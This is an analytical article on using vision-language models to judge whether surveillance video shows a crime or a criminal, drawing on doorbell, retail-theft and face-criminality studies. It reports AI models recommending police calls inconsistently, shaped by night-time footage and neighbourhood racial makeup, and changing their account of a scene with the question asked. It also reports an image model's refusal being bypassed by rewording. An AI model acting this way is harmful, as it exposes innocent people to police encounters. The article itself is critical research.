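# Asking AI models whether a person in a video is a criminal: question wording, presumption of guilt and fairness

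## What such a request is and how a model answers it

People now give AI models video from doorbells, shop cameras or research archives and ask whether it shows a crime. The model returns a few words or a number, and somebody acts on the result. A homeowner may ignore the clip or call the police, and a shop may send a guard to look. Most of these systems use, or are moving towards, a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Its answer depends on the footage, which frames it receives, how the question is worded and what kinds of answer the question allows.

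### One doorstep, five questions

Take a dull case. At night a person comes to a front door, waits, looks at some papers and leaves. The householder has a camera above the door and does not recognise the visitor. Here are five things the householder, or the camera's software, could ask a model about the clip:

- "Describe what happens."
- "Is a crime happening?"
- "Is this person a criminal?"
- "Should the police be called?"
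- "What is this thief taking?"

The five questions are different requests about the same forty seconds or so of footage. The case is a lightly altered version of a real doorbell clip from *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), which compared answers to the second and fourth questions. The darkness and the departure are invented, and the people who labelled the real clip saw a visitor waiting for someone to come to the door.

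### How video reaches the model

A vision-language model has one component that converts each picture into a long series of numbers. A language model, like those behind ordinary chatbots, processes those numbers along with the typed question and produces a reply one fragment of a word at a time. This approach is attractive largely because nobody has to train the model on burglaries first. In such "zero-shot" use, the model gets instructions but no worked examples or special training. *Zero-Shot Retail Theft Detection via Orchestrated Vision Models* (Yagersew, 2026) describes Paza, a shoplifting detector that consists entirely of ready-made models.

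The model usually receives a handful of still images from the video. Jain and colleagues took one frame from each second of a clip and dropped those before a person appeared or after the person left. If more than ten remained, they kept ten evenly spaced ones. They shrank every frame to 512 by 512 pixels, which is about an eighth of the pixels in a full high-definition image.

Over the forty seconds of the doorstep video, the model gets about one still every four seconds and no sound, so it can't hear a knock or a shout of "delivery!" The stills can miss a quick theft, such as the visitor lifting an envelope out of the letterbox, or an action that would clear the visitor, such as pushing a leaflet through the door. If the picture is small and dark, it may be impossible to tell whether the papers are a delivery list or the householder's post.

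Test results from Paza, which sends the model five frames per clip, show how much this might matter. The system missed 35 of 86 clips of people hiding goods under clothing or in bags, recorded in a controlled retail setting. Yagersew blames the gaps between frames, citing the model's descriptions of the missed clips, one of which has the items staying on the table throughout. That is plausible, but it doesn't prove that the model would have recognised the thefts if it had received the right frames. In live use, Paza takes its five frames from the five seconds around a suspicious movement. Yagersew expects it to miss far fewer thefts this way, though this is a forecast rather than a measured result.

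Shorter clips close the gaps but give the model less context. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) cut surveillance footage into one-, two- or three-second pieces, because an alarm about a fight is most useful when the first blow lands. A one-second piece of the doorstep clip shows a person standing in the dark. The arrival, wait and departure, which together make the scene look like an ordinary visit, are in other pieces.

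### Who asks

When the study by Jain and colleagues came out, MIT News said in *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance* that language models might not yet be in use in real surveillance. Home cameras have changed quickly since then. In June 2026, Prospero (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google* that Apple was adding descriptive alerts to its home-camera service, as two rivals already had. That September, the camera maker Arlo (2026) announced a new version of its subscription service that goes beyond description. It includes a feature called Threat Assessment, which Morgan (2026), in *Arlo’s new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*, presents as better detection of high-risk situations.

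Shops are an older market. Veesion, which Yagersew calls the market leader, serves more than 5,000 stores in over 50 countries with a model trained on years of theft footage. Paza attempts the same job with a general vision-language model for $50 to $100 a month per store, against $200 to $500 for the commercial systems. To keep costs down, it uses a cheap program to track each shopper and queries the expensive model only if the person has lingered for three seconds and has also come near an object, moved a hand towards the torso or apparently picked something up, all of which many honest shoppers do.

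A camera's alert often reaches the police through the camera's owner. *Arlo Europe adds Emergency SOS to smart camera service* (Salivio, 2026) describes a button on the phone's lock screen that connects the user to local emergency services after a camera has detected suspicious activity. The user decides whether to press it, but whoever takes the call hears about the visitor from someone who has just read an alert. Police bodies also take part in the research. One of the four researchers behind *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) works at the Dutch National Policelab AI. The team started from the problem that cameras far outnumber the people available to watch them. They tested four small, freely available models and concluded that such models were not yet reliable enough for complex surveillance without human control.

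Researchers have made such requests the longest. They call the task video anomaly detection, which means finding unusual events in video, including crimes. The work of Yao and colleagues and the benchmark described at the end of this section are both part of this research.

In a commercial system, the person who cares about the answer rarely writes the question. A developer writes it once, and the system uses it for every clip. Sometimes a program has rewritten the question to raise a score on test examples. The householder sees "suspicious person at front door" but doesn't know what question the model was given.

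### What comes back

The simplest answer is yes or no. Yao and colleagues told their model to output a single digit, 1 for an anomaly and 0 for none, with no other text. This format is easy for software to process but leaves no room for uncertainty or explanation.

Other systems ask for a score. Paza's model must return one of three verdicts (confirmed, uncertain or normal), a confidence figure from 0 to 100 and a sentence on what it observed. The model generates the figure as text, like the rest of its reply. The figure resembles a probability, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that 80% of clips scored 80 show thefts.

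A description does not explicitly accuse anyone. Amazon's Ring cameras, for example, now send notes such as "A person walking down the deck stairs" (CNY News, *Ring Cameras Now Describe What They See, Not Just That Motion Happened*). But a description can still be used to reach a verdict later. In the set-up of Benschop and colleagues, the vision-language model describes the video, and a second model, which never receives the video, scores how well that description fits each label on a list. The label with the highest score is chosen. If "person waiting at a door" is not on the list, someone waiting at a door gets whichever listed label comes closest.

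Models also hedge and refuse, even when told to answer yes or no. Jain and colleagues received hedges such as "It depends" and refusals such as "Sorry I can't help with identifying or making assumptions about people in images". They treated the two separately because a hedge, unlike a refusal, usually contains some judgement of the scene.

Somebody then has to decide how the software handles an answer that is neither yes nor no. Paza sends an alert for both "uncertain" and "confirmed". If the model answers "uncertain" about the doorstep scene, such a system sends the same alert about the visitor as it would about a confirmed thief, except for the word on the screen.

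### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a system judges 200 clips, and people have already established which of them show a theft. The counts are made up.

| | System flags the clip | System does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip shows a theft | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Clip shows no theft | 8 | 92 | 100 |

**Recall** is the share of real incidents that the system flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The **false positive rate** is the share of innocent cases that it flags, here 8 of 100, or 8%. **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct. The system raised 68 flags and 60 were right, so its precision is 88%.

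Precision depends heavily on how common thefts are among the clips, so it is a poor measure of an innocent shopper's risk of being flagged. If the same system reviews 10,000 clips, of which 100 show a theft, it still catches 60 of the thefts. It also flags 8% of the 9,900 innocent clips, or 792 people, so its precision drops to 7%.

The made-up counts are close to Paza's real ones. In its test, Paza caught 51 thefts, missed 35, and raised false alarms on 6 of 83 innocent clips. Yagersew reports the resulting precision of 89.5% and argues that high precision means staff can trust the alerts. That would follow if about half the clips reaching the model in a real shop showed a theft, as in the test. The program that picks out lingering shoppers presumably makes theft more common in those clips than among shoppers in general, but hardly raises the share to half.

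A system can also reach high precision by flagging almost nothing. When Yao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (a cheap model that Google has since superseded) a short human-written prompt and one-second clips, its precision was 100% and its recall was under 2%, meaning that all its alarms were correct but it missed more than 98% of the cases it should have flagged.

Accuracy, the share of all clips judged correctly, does not show a model's false positive rate, the share of peaceful clips it wrongly flags. Benschop and colleagues ran four models on videos that either did or did not show a fight. The most accurate model got 86% right and had a false positive rate of 20.5%. Another got 83% right with a false positive rate of 8.5%. Someone choosing by accuracy would pick the first model, which is three percentage points more accurate but wrongly flags more than twice as many peaceful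 scenes.

All these figures depend on a cut-off, the score at which a clip is flagged. **AUC**, short for "area under the curve", doesn't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen real incident scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. Suppose three theft clips score 90, 60 and 30, and three innocent clips score 70, 20 and 10. The theft clip scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scoring would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

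Raising the cut-off in this example from 50 to 80 removes the one false alarm, but the system then misses one of the two thefts it had caught. The AUC stays at 0.78. AUC is therefore useful for comparing systems but, as Yao and colleagues point out, of little help to an operator who has to decide when an alarm should go off. A shop could install a system with an excellent AUC and still wrongly accuse many customers because someone set the cut-off too low.

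### UCF-Crime and its "Arrest" class

Many published scores in this field come from UCF-Crime, a standard test that Waqas Sultani, Chen Chen and Mubarak Shah released in 2018. It holds 1,900 surveillance videos, about 128 hours in all, and half of them contain an anomaly. The footage has a low resolution of 240 by 320 pixels and came from YouTube and LiveLeak, a site known for raw and often violent clips. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that the collectors found it using search terms in several languages. Researchers commonly report results as AUC over single frames, as in *Motion-Aware Feature for Improved Video Anomaly Detection* (2019). This score measures how well a system ranks moments of video, not how many people it rightly or wrongly accuses.

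*Video Anomaly Detection in 10 Years* (2024) lists the 13 classes in the anomalous half. Four relate to theft (shoplifting, stealing, burglary and robbery) and four to violence (fighting, assault, abuse and shooting). The other five are vandalism, arson, explosion, road accident and arrest. Despite the collection's name, some classes need not involve a crime, since a road accident may be nobody's fault and an explosion may be accidental.

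This collection counts "Arrest" as an anomaly, on a par with robbery, although an arrest is normally a lawful act by the police and the person in handcuffs may turn out to have done nothing wrong. *Anomaly Recognition from surveillance videos using 3D Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) notes that four videos in the class contain no arrest at all. They show officers tracking someone, whom the paper calls a "culprit". A system that does well on this class has learned to group footage of police pursuing or holding a person with footage of crimes. The label applies to the whole video and doesn't mark which of the people in it, if any, did something wrong.

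## Judging an act and judging a person

The "Arrest" class mixes what people do on camera with what they are guilty of. The word "criminal" can cause the same confusion, because people use it for at least four different things. Suppose a camera films someone who picks up a parcel from a doorstep and leaves with it. Anyone who asks a model whether this is criminal may want to know about a movement (whether the person took the parcel) or an offence (whether taking it was theft, as the law defines theft). They may also be asking about guilt (whether this person has to answer for what happened, which a small child would not) or a type (whether this is the sort of person who steals).

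Footage can settle how a person moved, provided that the model gets the right frames. It can help establish whether the act was an offence and sometimes whether the person is guilty, though the deciding facts usually aren't in the video. It can't show whether someone is a criminal type, and the long record of attempts to read criminality from faces gives little reason to think such a type exists.

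One of the householder's five questions about the doorstep clip, "Is a crime happening?", is about an offence. Another, "Is this person a criminal?", could be about whether the person is guilty of an offence or what type of person they are, and the wording doesn't specify which.

### Offence, unlawfulness, culpability

Many legal systems keep these questions separate. German scholars developed a three-stage analysis of crime in the early twentieth century, and Dubber (2005), in *The Promise of German Criminal Law*, lists Spain, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the countries that German criminal law theory has influenced. The first stage is the offence, meaning whether the conduct matches every element of a crime defined by statute. The second is unlawfulness, which is missing if the person had a justification such as self-defence. The third is culpability, meaning whether it is fair to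 hold this person responsible.

Dubber illustrates the stages with a killing. Someone who intentionally kills another person appears to have committed murder. If they did it to stop a deadly attack, they acted lawfully. If nobody attacked them but they were insane at the time, the killing was unlawful, but they are not to blame for it.

For theft, video evidence is already incomplete at the offence stage. Under section 242 of the German Criminal Code, which Lewik's *Theft (Section 242, German Criminal Code)* reproduces in English, a thief takes goods "belonging to another" and does so "with the intention of unlawfully appropriating them". A camera can record someone taking a parcel but not who owns it, since the parcel looks the same whoever ordered it. Intention has to be inferred, sometimes from decent evidence, as when a shopper glances round, slides a bottle under a coat and walks past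 the tills. But a traveller who mistakenly lifts someone else's black suitcase off the carousel makes the same movements as a luggage thief. Under section 16 of the code, in the English translation on the legal database juris, a person who is unaware of a fact that forms part of the offence lacks intention, so the traveller has not committed theft.

Whether an act is unlawful often depends on what happened before the clip began. Section 32 allows any defensive action that is necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or someone else. A recording that starts early enough can clear a suspect by showing who attacked first. A one-second clip from it may show only the defender's punch, and if the clip has no sound, viewers can't hear any spoken threat.

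Necessity and consent are even harder to capture on video. A passer-by who smashes a stranger's car window to free a child from the heat damages property but acts lawfully under section 34, because the child's life far outweighs the damage to the car. A camera across the street may show the hammer but not the child. Two people sparring in a gym hurt each other by agreement, which is lawful under section 228 unless the act offends common decency.

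Footage helps least in judging culpability. Under section 19, nobody under 14 acts with guilt. Video might support a rough guess at age, but it can't distinguish a tall thirteen-year-old from a short fifteen-year-old. Section 20 covers people whose mental disorder leaves them unable to understand that an act is unlawful, or to act on that understanding. In a silent clip, such a person could easily look drunk or aggressive. Section 35 can excuse someone who breaks the law to avert a danger to the life of a relative, who may be miles from the camera. If a thirteen-year-old steals the parcel, the model should answer yes when a householder asks whether there was an offence, but no when asked whether the child is guilty.

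Even a perfect recording doesn't establish which law applies. *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion* (Bowyer, King and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of cannabis, which was illegal under US federal law while about fifteen states had decriminalised recreational use. To determine whether someone smoking it on camera is committing an offence, a model needs information about where and when the clip was shot and which jurisdiction's law the user means.

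A developer might fix some of this by making the model go through the stages in order. In *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Jeong and Lee (2026) tried this with small language models and written criminal cases. The innocent cases in the test below were rewritten versions of real cases.

| Set-up | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
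|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 30% | 30% |
| Three stages | 18% | 22% |
| Three stages, after listing who did what, to whom and with what intent | 53% | 96% |
| The same, with a "defence lawyer" arguing at each stage | 11% | 66% |

With the plain request, the model convicted the innocent exactly as often as the guilty, so its verdicts gave no information about guilt. The three stages by themselves barely improved on that. With the list of facts, the model convicted nearly all of the guilty but also more than half of the innocent. Jeong and Lee blame the case files, which are written from the prosecution's side and which the models accept as true. Adding the lawyer, which is the same model instructed to look for reasonable doubt, protected the innocent most, but a third of the guilty were then acquitted. The version with the lawyer still convicted in 17% of real South Korean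 cases that had ended in acquittal.

All these models read an account that mentioned things like threats, ownership and state of mind. A model that judges footage lacks most of that information, so the three stages are more useful for identifying what is missing than for reaching a verdict.

### Four hard cases

In the parcel example, the person on camera might be a neighbour who has agreed by text message to collect it. The neighbour would move just as a porch thief does, but this would not be theft, because the neighbour intends to give the parcel to its owner. The only evidence of that intention is in the text messages on their phones. If the neighbour later decides to keep the parcel, any crime takes place off camera.

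A woman who levers open the door of her own car because she locked her keys inside isn't stealing it, though she looks very suspicious on video. A police officer could establish that the car is hers in a couple of minutes by asking for her papers. A model given ten stills can at best read the number plate, which identifies the owner only to someone with access to the vehicle register.

In a staged theft, an actor hides goods with the shop's permission. Staged thefts matter because researchers need footage of thefts, and real ones are hard to film. The theft clips used to test Paza, the shoplifting detector, were staged, so presumably nobody in them stole anything. Such clips can test whether a system recognises someone putting goods in a bag. The 51 that Paza caught show that it can recognise this movement, but not how well it would distinguish a thief from a customer who puts a scarf in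 her own bag and pays for it at the till.

Finally, the police arrest some people whom a court or prosecutor later clears. Footage of an arrest shows that officers suspected someone, and the law presumes that person innocent until a court convicts. Even a conviction can be wrong. Bowyer and colleagues print a photograph of Thomas Doswell, who spent 19 years in jail for a crime he did not commit before DNA evidence freed him. They also cite figures showing that guilty pleas account for roughly 95% of convictions in the United States, and that 15% of convicted people who later turned out to be innocent had pleaded guilty. Among those exonerated of drug crimes, the share was 66%. Footage of Doswell's arrest would have fitted the "Arrest" class, and no model could have told from it that he was innocent.

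### Reading crime from a face

In all four cases, someone could in principle find the missing fact, but it is doubtful that there is any fact about whether a person is a criminal type.

The idea owes much to Cesare Lombroso, an Italian professor. In the early 1870s, as Little recounts on the History website, Lombroso examined the body of Giuseppe Villella, who had gone to prison for theft and arson, and found an indentation at the back of the skull that reminded him of ape skulls. He came to argue that criminals are born that way and can be identified by their jaw, forehead and ears. Bowyer and colleagues attribute the eventual rejection of this work to its lack of valid control groups. Measuring convicts' skulls proves little without also measuring those of comparable people who are not convicts.

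Bowyer and colleagues also make an objection that needs no data. They consider five photographs of one person, taken before the person ever thought of crime, after they decided to commit one, after they committed it, in prison, and after release. A developer has to choose which of these to label "criminal". Labeling all five implies that the face showed the crime years in advance. Starting the label at the second photograph implies that forming a plan changes a face; starting at the third, that committing the crime does; and starting at the fourth, that a conviction does. The first option is Lombroso's view, and nobody seriously defends the others.

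Researchers have still tried to identify criminals from their faces with machine learning. In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend programs they had trained on 1,856 identity photographs of Chinese men, 730 of them labelled as criminals. The best program, a neural network, classified 89.5% of the photographs correctly. Wu and Zhang had expected to refute the old belief that criminality shows in the face, but they presented the result as evidence for it.

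The study's weakness is that its photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. Police departments supplied or published the pictures of criminals (330 of them were of wanted suspects, although the paper elsewhere describes the whole group as convicted). The other 1,126 came from the web, mostly from staff photographs on the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, and people tend to look pleasant in such pictures. Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study written for a course, offers the rival explanation that the network learned to spot a faint smile. Wu and Zhang had reported that in the criminals' photographs the upper lip was on average 23% more curved, and the angle from the nose to the corners of the mouth 20% smaller. A smile straightens the upper lip and spreads the corners of the mouth, so faint smiles among the non-criminals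 would produce both differences.

The critics had only six sample photographs and some composite faces to go on, so they couldn't prove this. Wu and Zhang replied that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles, only faces that looked "somewhat more relaxed". This hardly helps, since a relaxed expression is no better a sign of honesty than a smile. They also pointed to a check in which they assigned the labels at random and accuracy dropped to 48%, about chance. The check is a good answer to the worry that the network had simply memorised the photographs, but it doesn't address the worry about smiles. The two sets of pictures do differ, and the dispute is over whether the difference has anything to do with crime.

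Even if the network did pick up something about the shape of faces, it might have learned to predict who gets convicted rather than who offends, because some studies find that juries convict unattractive defendants more readily. Wu and Zhang conceded that treating convictions as the truth was "a serious oversight" and that they had not controlled for social class. They guessed that accuracy would fall if they did.

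Their own arithmetic is perhaps the best argument against using such a program. They took the network to flag 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else, and put the share of criminals in the population at 0.36%. The chance that a flagged man is a criminal is then

(0.89 × 0.0036) / (0.89 × 0.0036 + 0.07 × 0.9964) ≈ 4.4%.

So about 22 of every 23 men the program flagged would be innocent, even if it worked as well on the street as on the photographs Wu and Zhang collected. They gave this figure in a later reply to their critics, to calm people down, and said they strongly opposed any practical use of the method. The first reactions to the paper had been harsh. The Intercept's *Troubling Study Says Artificial Intelligence Can Predict Who Will Be Criminals* (2016), published the same month as the paper, quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who called it "literal phrenology", after the old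 practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. Wu and Zhang had drawn on research by the psychologist Alexander Todorov, who studies how far people agree in their first impressions of a face, which doesn't show that those impressions are true. Todorov himself became a critic of such classifiers, and wrote *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (physiognomy is the reading of character from faces) with Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell.

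A second attempt claimed 97% accuracy, but Hashemi and Hall (2020) withdrew the article in *Retraction Note* because they had not asked their ethics committee for approval before using people's biometric data. That reason is unrelated to whether the program worked, but Bowyer and colleagues explain why the 97% figure was meaningless.

All the "criminal" faces were police mugshots from one US government database, digitised from printed photographs with a single model of camera. The "non-criminal" faces came from five research collections of colour photographs, taken from life with various cameras. Hashemi and Hall converted these to grey to match the mugshots, but the two groups still differed in camera, file format and processing. A neural network will use any consistent difference between groups, and several of these were easier to detect than any difference in the faces. Hashemi and Hall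 acknowledged that the problem "might have slightly contributed" to the result. A mugshot also records only an arrest, which doesn't establish that the person committed a crime.

Bowyer and colleagues showed that even a much cruder program, which only counts the directions of edges in small patches of a picture, could tell mugshots from ordinary faces. They trained it on mugshots from the same database and ordinary faces from another collection, and it reached 95.9% accuracy. But it also labelled as criminal 63% of 689 faces from a third collection, whose subjects had probably committed hardly any crimes. Neither pair of face researchers had reported a check of this kind.

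Bowyer and colleagues mention one study that offers some support for the idea. It took all its photographs from a single source, and its human judges did slightly better than chance. Its author thought that things other than the face probably explained much of this result, and warned against using it in criminal justice. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that a more convincing experiment would use pairs of identical twins in which only one twin has a criminal record.

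### Giving a face a criminal record

Image models have revived the old stereotype, because they can produce a "criminal" face on request. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, October 2026) tested this with models from Google and OpenAI. The researchers used AI-generated portraits to avoid altering the faces of real people. They asked the models to make each person look Hispanic, Asian, Black or White, and to look as if they did or did not have a criminal record. A second version of the request described a character in a thriller who would turn out at the end to be innocent or to have a record. The models complied more than 97% of the time.

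Datta and colleagues then trained a separate program to tell the "record" pictures from the "no record" pictures. If the image models had produced similar pictures for both requests, the program would have been right about half the time, as it roughly was when both sets came from the same request. For the two versions of the request, it was right 71% and 77% of the time on pictures from Google's model, and 86% and 87% on pictures from OpenAI's. These are averages of three runs with a margin of about ten points either way, so the lowest figure is much weaker evidence of a difference than the highest.

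The image models evidently contain a stereotype of someone with a criminal record and apply it to any face they are given. They presumably picked it up from mugshots, films and news pictures. But the result can't show that real criminals look like this, because the people in the portraits don't exist and have no records. The program could only learn to tell which instruction the image model had received. Hashemi and Hall's network, which sorted mugshots from other photographs, had much the same limitation.

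The resemblance was even closer under an earlier wording of the request, when the two sets of pictures were about 97% separable. Datta and colleagues then found that the model had been adding mugshot backgrounds and police placards, so they rewrote the request to forbid both. The remaining difference may not have been entirely in the faces. In their parallel experiment on sexual orientation, the pictures remained separable when cropped to the face, but they describe no such crop for the criminal-record pictures, where clothing or lighting might still contribute to the difference.

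The earlier wording also produced far more refusals. OpenAI's model refused 79.3% of requests to make someone look Black and with a criminal record, compared with 17.3% of requests to make someone look Black and without one. It refused the criminal-record version more often for every group, but the gap was widest for Black people. This looks like a safeguard against a known stereotype, but if so, it was weak, because the model accepted nearly every reworded request for a Black person with a criminal record.

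Qwen, a model that anyone can download, drew the stereotype less clearly, and the sorting program did little better than chance with it, at 54% and 61%. Datta and colleagues ran their main tests in December 2025 and early January 2026. Informal repeats of some requests as late as August gave similar patterns of compliance and refusal.

Datta and colleagues asked the models to infer sexual orientation from a face, and the models nearly always refused, even though they would readily draw a "gay" or a "straight" one. They report no such test for criminality, which is the test that would matter to someone whose doorbell camera has just filmed a stranger. A model that can draw a criminal-looking face may well treat a similar face in a video with more suspicion.

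## Saying a crime occurred and advising a call to the police

Two of the householder's five questions about the doorstep clip were "Is a crime happening?" and "Should the police be called?" The answers can differ, because a crime is happening if the visitor is doing something illegal, but the decision to call also depends on what the police could achieve, how soon they would come and how a needless visit would affect the person they stop. For example, it can be reasonable to call about a stranger trying the door handle who turns out to have the wrong house, and not to call about a stolen newspaper.

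Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet both questions about real doorbell footage. The developers have since replaced all three models, so the results describe the systems of early 2024. The researchers worry about software that acts on the models' advice. In Penn State's *AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance, researchers say*, Calacci warns of a "real, imminent, practical threat" that someone will use an off-the-shelf model to watch videos and call the police automatically.

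For the real clip behind the doorstep case, GPT-4 changed both its answer and its description of the scene depending on the question. When asked about a crime, it answered no, because the person was "simply standing near the door, checking or reading some papers". When asked about calling the police, it answered yes and described the papers as "what looks like someone else's mail".

### Two questions about 928 videos

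Owners of Ring cameras recorded the 928 clips in 2019 around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York, and shared them on the Neighbors app. Each clip lasted less than a minute and showed one person. At least two paid annotators labelled what the person was doing, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled 365 clips (39%) as showing a theft or a break-in. The share would be far lower in footage from an ordinary doorbell camera, since people post on Neighbors mainly about crime and safety. The annotators could not check who owned a parcel, so "crime" here means what looked like a crime to them.

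Each model received every clip three times with each question, which makes 2,784 answers per question. The two prompts differed only in the question. Both began with the statement that the frames showed "an unfamiliar person near someone's home". A video can't show that a person is unfamiliar, so the models had to take this from the prompt, and some of GPT-4's answers repeated it. Because both prompts contained the phrase, it can't by itself explain why the answers differed. It may have increased the number of recommended calls, but Jain and colleagues didn't test a prompt without it.

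The models rarely said that a crime had occurred. Gemini never did, GPT-4 did in 0.5% of its answers and Claude in about 12%. They recommended calling the police much more often: GPT-4 in 20% of its answers, Claude in 44% and Gemini in 46%. For clips without a crime, GPT-4 recommended it in 11.9% of its answers, Claude in 43.0% and Gemini in 38.5%.

The contradiction between answering that no crime occurred and then advising a call to the police is clearest in GPT-4, which nearly always gave an unqualified no when it answered the crime question at all. This pattern doesn't hold for all three models. Gemini hedged in 90% of its answers to the crime question, so it rarely answered that no crime had occurred.

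GPT-4 refused to answer 28% of the crime requests and 81% of the police requests. Jain and colleagues excluded these refusals from the percentages, partly because a company could get round them by rewording the question or asking again. That is reasonable, but it means GPT-4's police figures are based on about 540 answers. If a refusal counts as not recommending a call, GPT-4's rate of recommending one for clips without a crime drops from 11.9% to 2.6%. Which rate applies to a real product depends on what its software does after a refusal.

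Claude's rate of yes answers may be too low because Jain and colleagues counted an answer as yes only if it began with "Yes". One answer they print as an example of ambiguity includes the advice that it "would be reasonable to notify the proper authorities".

### Similar clips, different advice

Jain and colleagues use the term "norm inconsistency" for applying different norms in similar situations. This includes cases where a model's recommendation conflicts with its own account of the facts, or where it gives different advice about clips that show much the same thing. Readers can calculate from their published counts how often each model recommended calling the police for each activity. The table excludes GPT-4's refusals.

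| What the annotators saw | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor waits at the door | 9% | 27% | 46% |
| Visitor leaves at once or runs away | 18% | 65% | 35% |
| Visitor talks to the resident | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| Theft | 28% | 52% | 44% |
| Break-in, vehicle | 56% | 82% | 42% |
| Break-in, home | 78% | 57% | 59% |

The figures in GPT-4's column are in a sensible order, though the one for home break-ins is based on only 23 answers. Gemini recommended calling the police more often for people who came to the door and left than for thieves or people breaking into a home. Some of those visitors ran away, which is not a crime but might look suspicious. Claude recommended calling the police about as often for someone waiting on the doorstep as for someone breaking into a car.

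The models also disagreed with one another. GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer for 30% of clips, Gemini and Claude for 65%, and GPT-4 and Claude for 77%. These figures overstate how often one model recommended calling the police and another advised against it, because they count a hedge as different from a yes or no, and Claude hedged on 44% of the police questions. Still, the advice a householder received would have depended heavily on which company's model the camera used.

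Jain and colleagues used a linear regression to estimate how much each feature of a clip changes the chance that a model recommends calling the police when the other features stay the same. Clips filmed at night were 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to produce that recommendation, depending on the model. For all three models, this effect was larger than the difference between a clip of a theft and one of a visitor waiting at the door.

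The regression also gives R², the share of the variation in the answers that the recorded features account for. It was 0.37 for GPT-4, 0.25 for Gemini and 0.10 for Claude. With the activity as the only feature, it fell to 0.17, 0.14 and 0.02. Jain and colleagues conclude that much of the advice was arbitrary. The low figures don't quite prove that, since a model might have reacted to clothing or tools that the annotators had not recorded, and a linear regression on yes-or-no answers often has a low R² anyway. Repeated runs on the same clip disagreed in at most 10% of cases, so chance variation between runs can't be the main reason for the low figures, and the advice depended mostly on things in the frames other than the activity.

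The neighbourhood may have influenced whether the models recommended calling the police. Jain and colleagues matched each clip's location to census data, which the models never received. Other things being equal, GPT-4 was about 16 percentage points less likely to recommend a call in an area where 80% of residents were white than in one where 30% were. For Gemini, the difference was about 8 points. The estimate for Claude was in the same direction but too uncertain to count as an effect.

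This finding is weaker than it may sound. GPT-4's result comes only from the 257 videos on which it gave at least one answer, and Gemini's depends on the adjustment for other features. Without that adjustment, among clips showing a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white areas, at 65% against 52%. Gemini also used "casing the property" more often in answers about areas where most residents were not white, while GPT-4 mentioned delivery workers more often in answers about majority-white areas. But "house for burglary" was among the phrases typical of Gemini's answers about majority-white areas, so the phrases illustrate the finding rather than prove it. Nobody outside the companies could inspect the training data, and the cause remains unknown.

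Skin tone had no consistent effect. The regression found no clear difference for GPT-4 or Claude, but Gemini was about 6 points less likely to recommend calling the police about dark-skinned people, partly because it hedged more about them. Jain and colleagues suspect that this reflects the attention researchers have paid to skin-tone bias. Whether or not they are right, a company that tested only for skin tone could miss a neighbourhood effect, as Calacci warns in the Penn State article.

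### Better safe than sorry?

The best defence of the models is that they can be right that there was probably no crime and still be right to advise calling the police. People buy fire insurance for houses that probably won't burn down. GPT-4's answer about the doorstep clip included roughly this reason, that it is better to be cautious, and Claude's answers also mentioned erring on the side of caution.

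The argument is easy to put into numbers. Let p be the chance that the person is committing a crime, L the loss that a call would prevent if so, and C the cost of a call if not. Calling is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

A model can consistently answer no when asked whether a crime occurred and yes when asked whether to call the police. Suppose, using invented figures, that a call would prevent a $2,000 burglary and that a needless call costs the householder $20 worth of time. Calling is then the better choice if the chance of a crime is above 20/2,020, or about 1%. If the chance is 5%, not calling costs $100 on average and calling costs $19.

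But the $20 doesn't include harm to the person at the door. Officers may question, search or arrest someone who was delivering leaflets, and these encounters sometimes turn violent. If that harm and the officers' time average $500 in total, C is $520 and the threshold rises to 21%. At a 5% chance of crime, calling now costs $494 on average and not calling costs $100, so the advice should be not to call.

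The benefit of calling may also be smaller. If the police arrive in time in only one case out of five, L falls to $400 and the threshold rises to 57%. But a householder who fears an armed intruder might put L at $50,000, which brings the threshold back to about 1% even with the visitor's $500 included. The defence is therefore sound in principle, but it can't justify a particular call without the costs, and neither prompt included them. It also covers only when to call, not how sure anyone should be before declaring the visitor guilty.

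The study gives the defence some unexpected support. When GPT-4 answered "no crime", the annotators had seen a crime in the clip about 35% of the time, barely less than the 39% in the whole sample. A householder would have learned almost nothing from that answer, so it was not absurd to ignore it and call the police.

At an ordinary front door, however, crimes are much rarer. Suppose they appear in 1% of clips and Gemini performs as it did in the study. Out of 1,000 clips, it would recommend reporting roughly 6 of the 10 crimes and 381 innocent people to the police, so only 1.5% of the calls would concern a crime. That is slightly above the 1% threshold based only on the householder's time, but far below the 21% threshold that also takes the person reported into account.

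High stakes can justify a low threshold for recommending a call to the police, but inconsistency between clips is harder to defend. Someone breaking into a car is surely more likely to be committing a crime than someone waiting at a door, so if caution requires reporting the visitor, it should also require reporting the break-in. Yet with night and the other features held constant, Claude was 26 points less likely to recommend a call for a vehicle break-in than for a waiting visitor.

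In the regression, the rate at which Claude advised calling the police differed by only 6 points between attempted home break-ins and waiting visitors, which is within the margin of error. The difference should be much larger if, as a defender could argue, the advice is given because a stranger at the door threatens the people inside, whereas a car thief threatens only a car.

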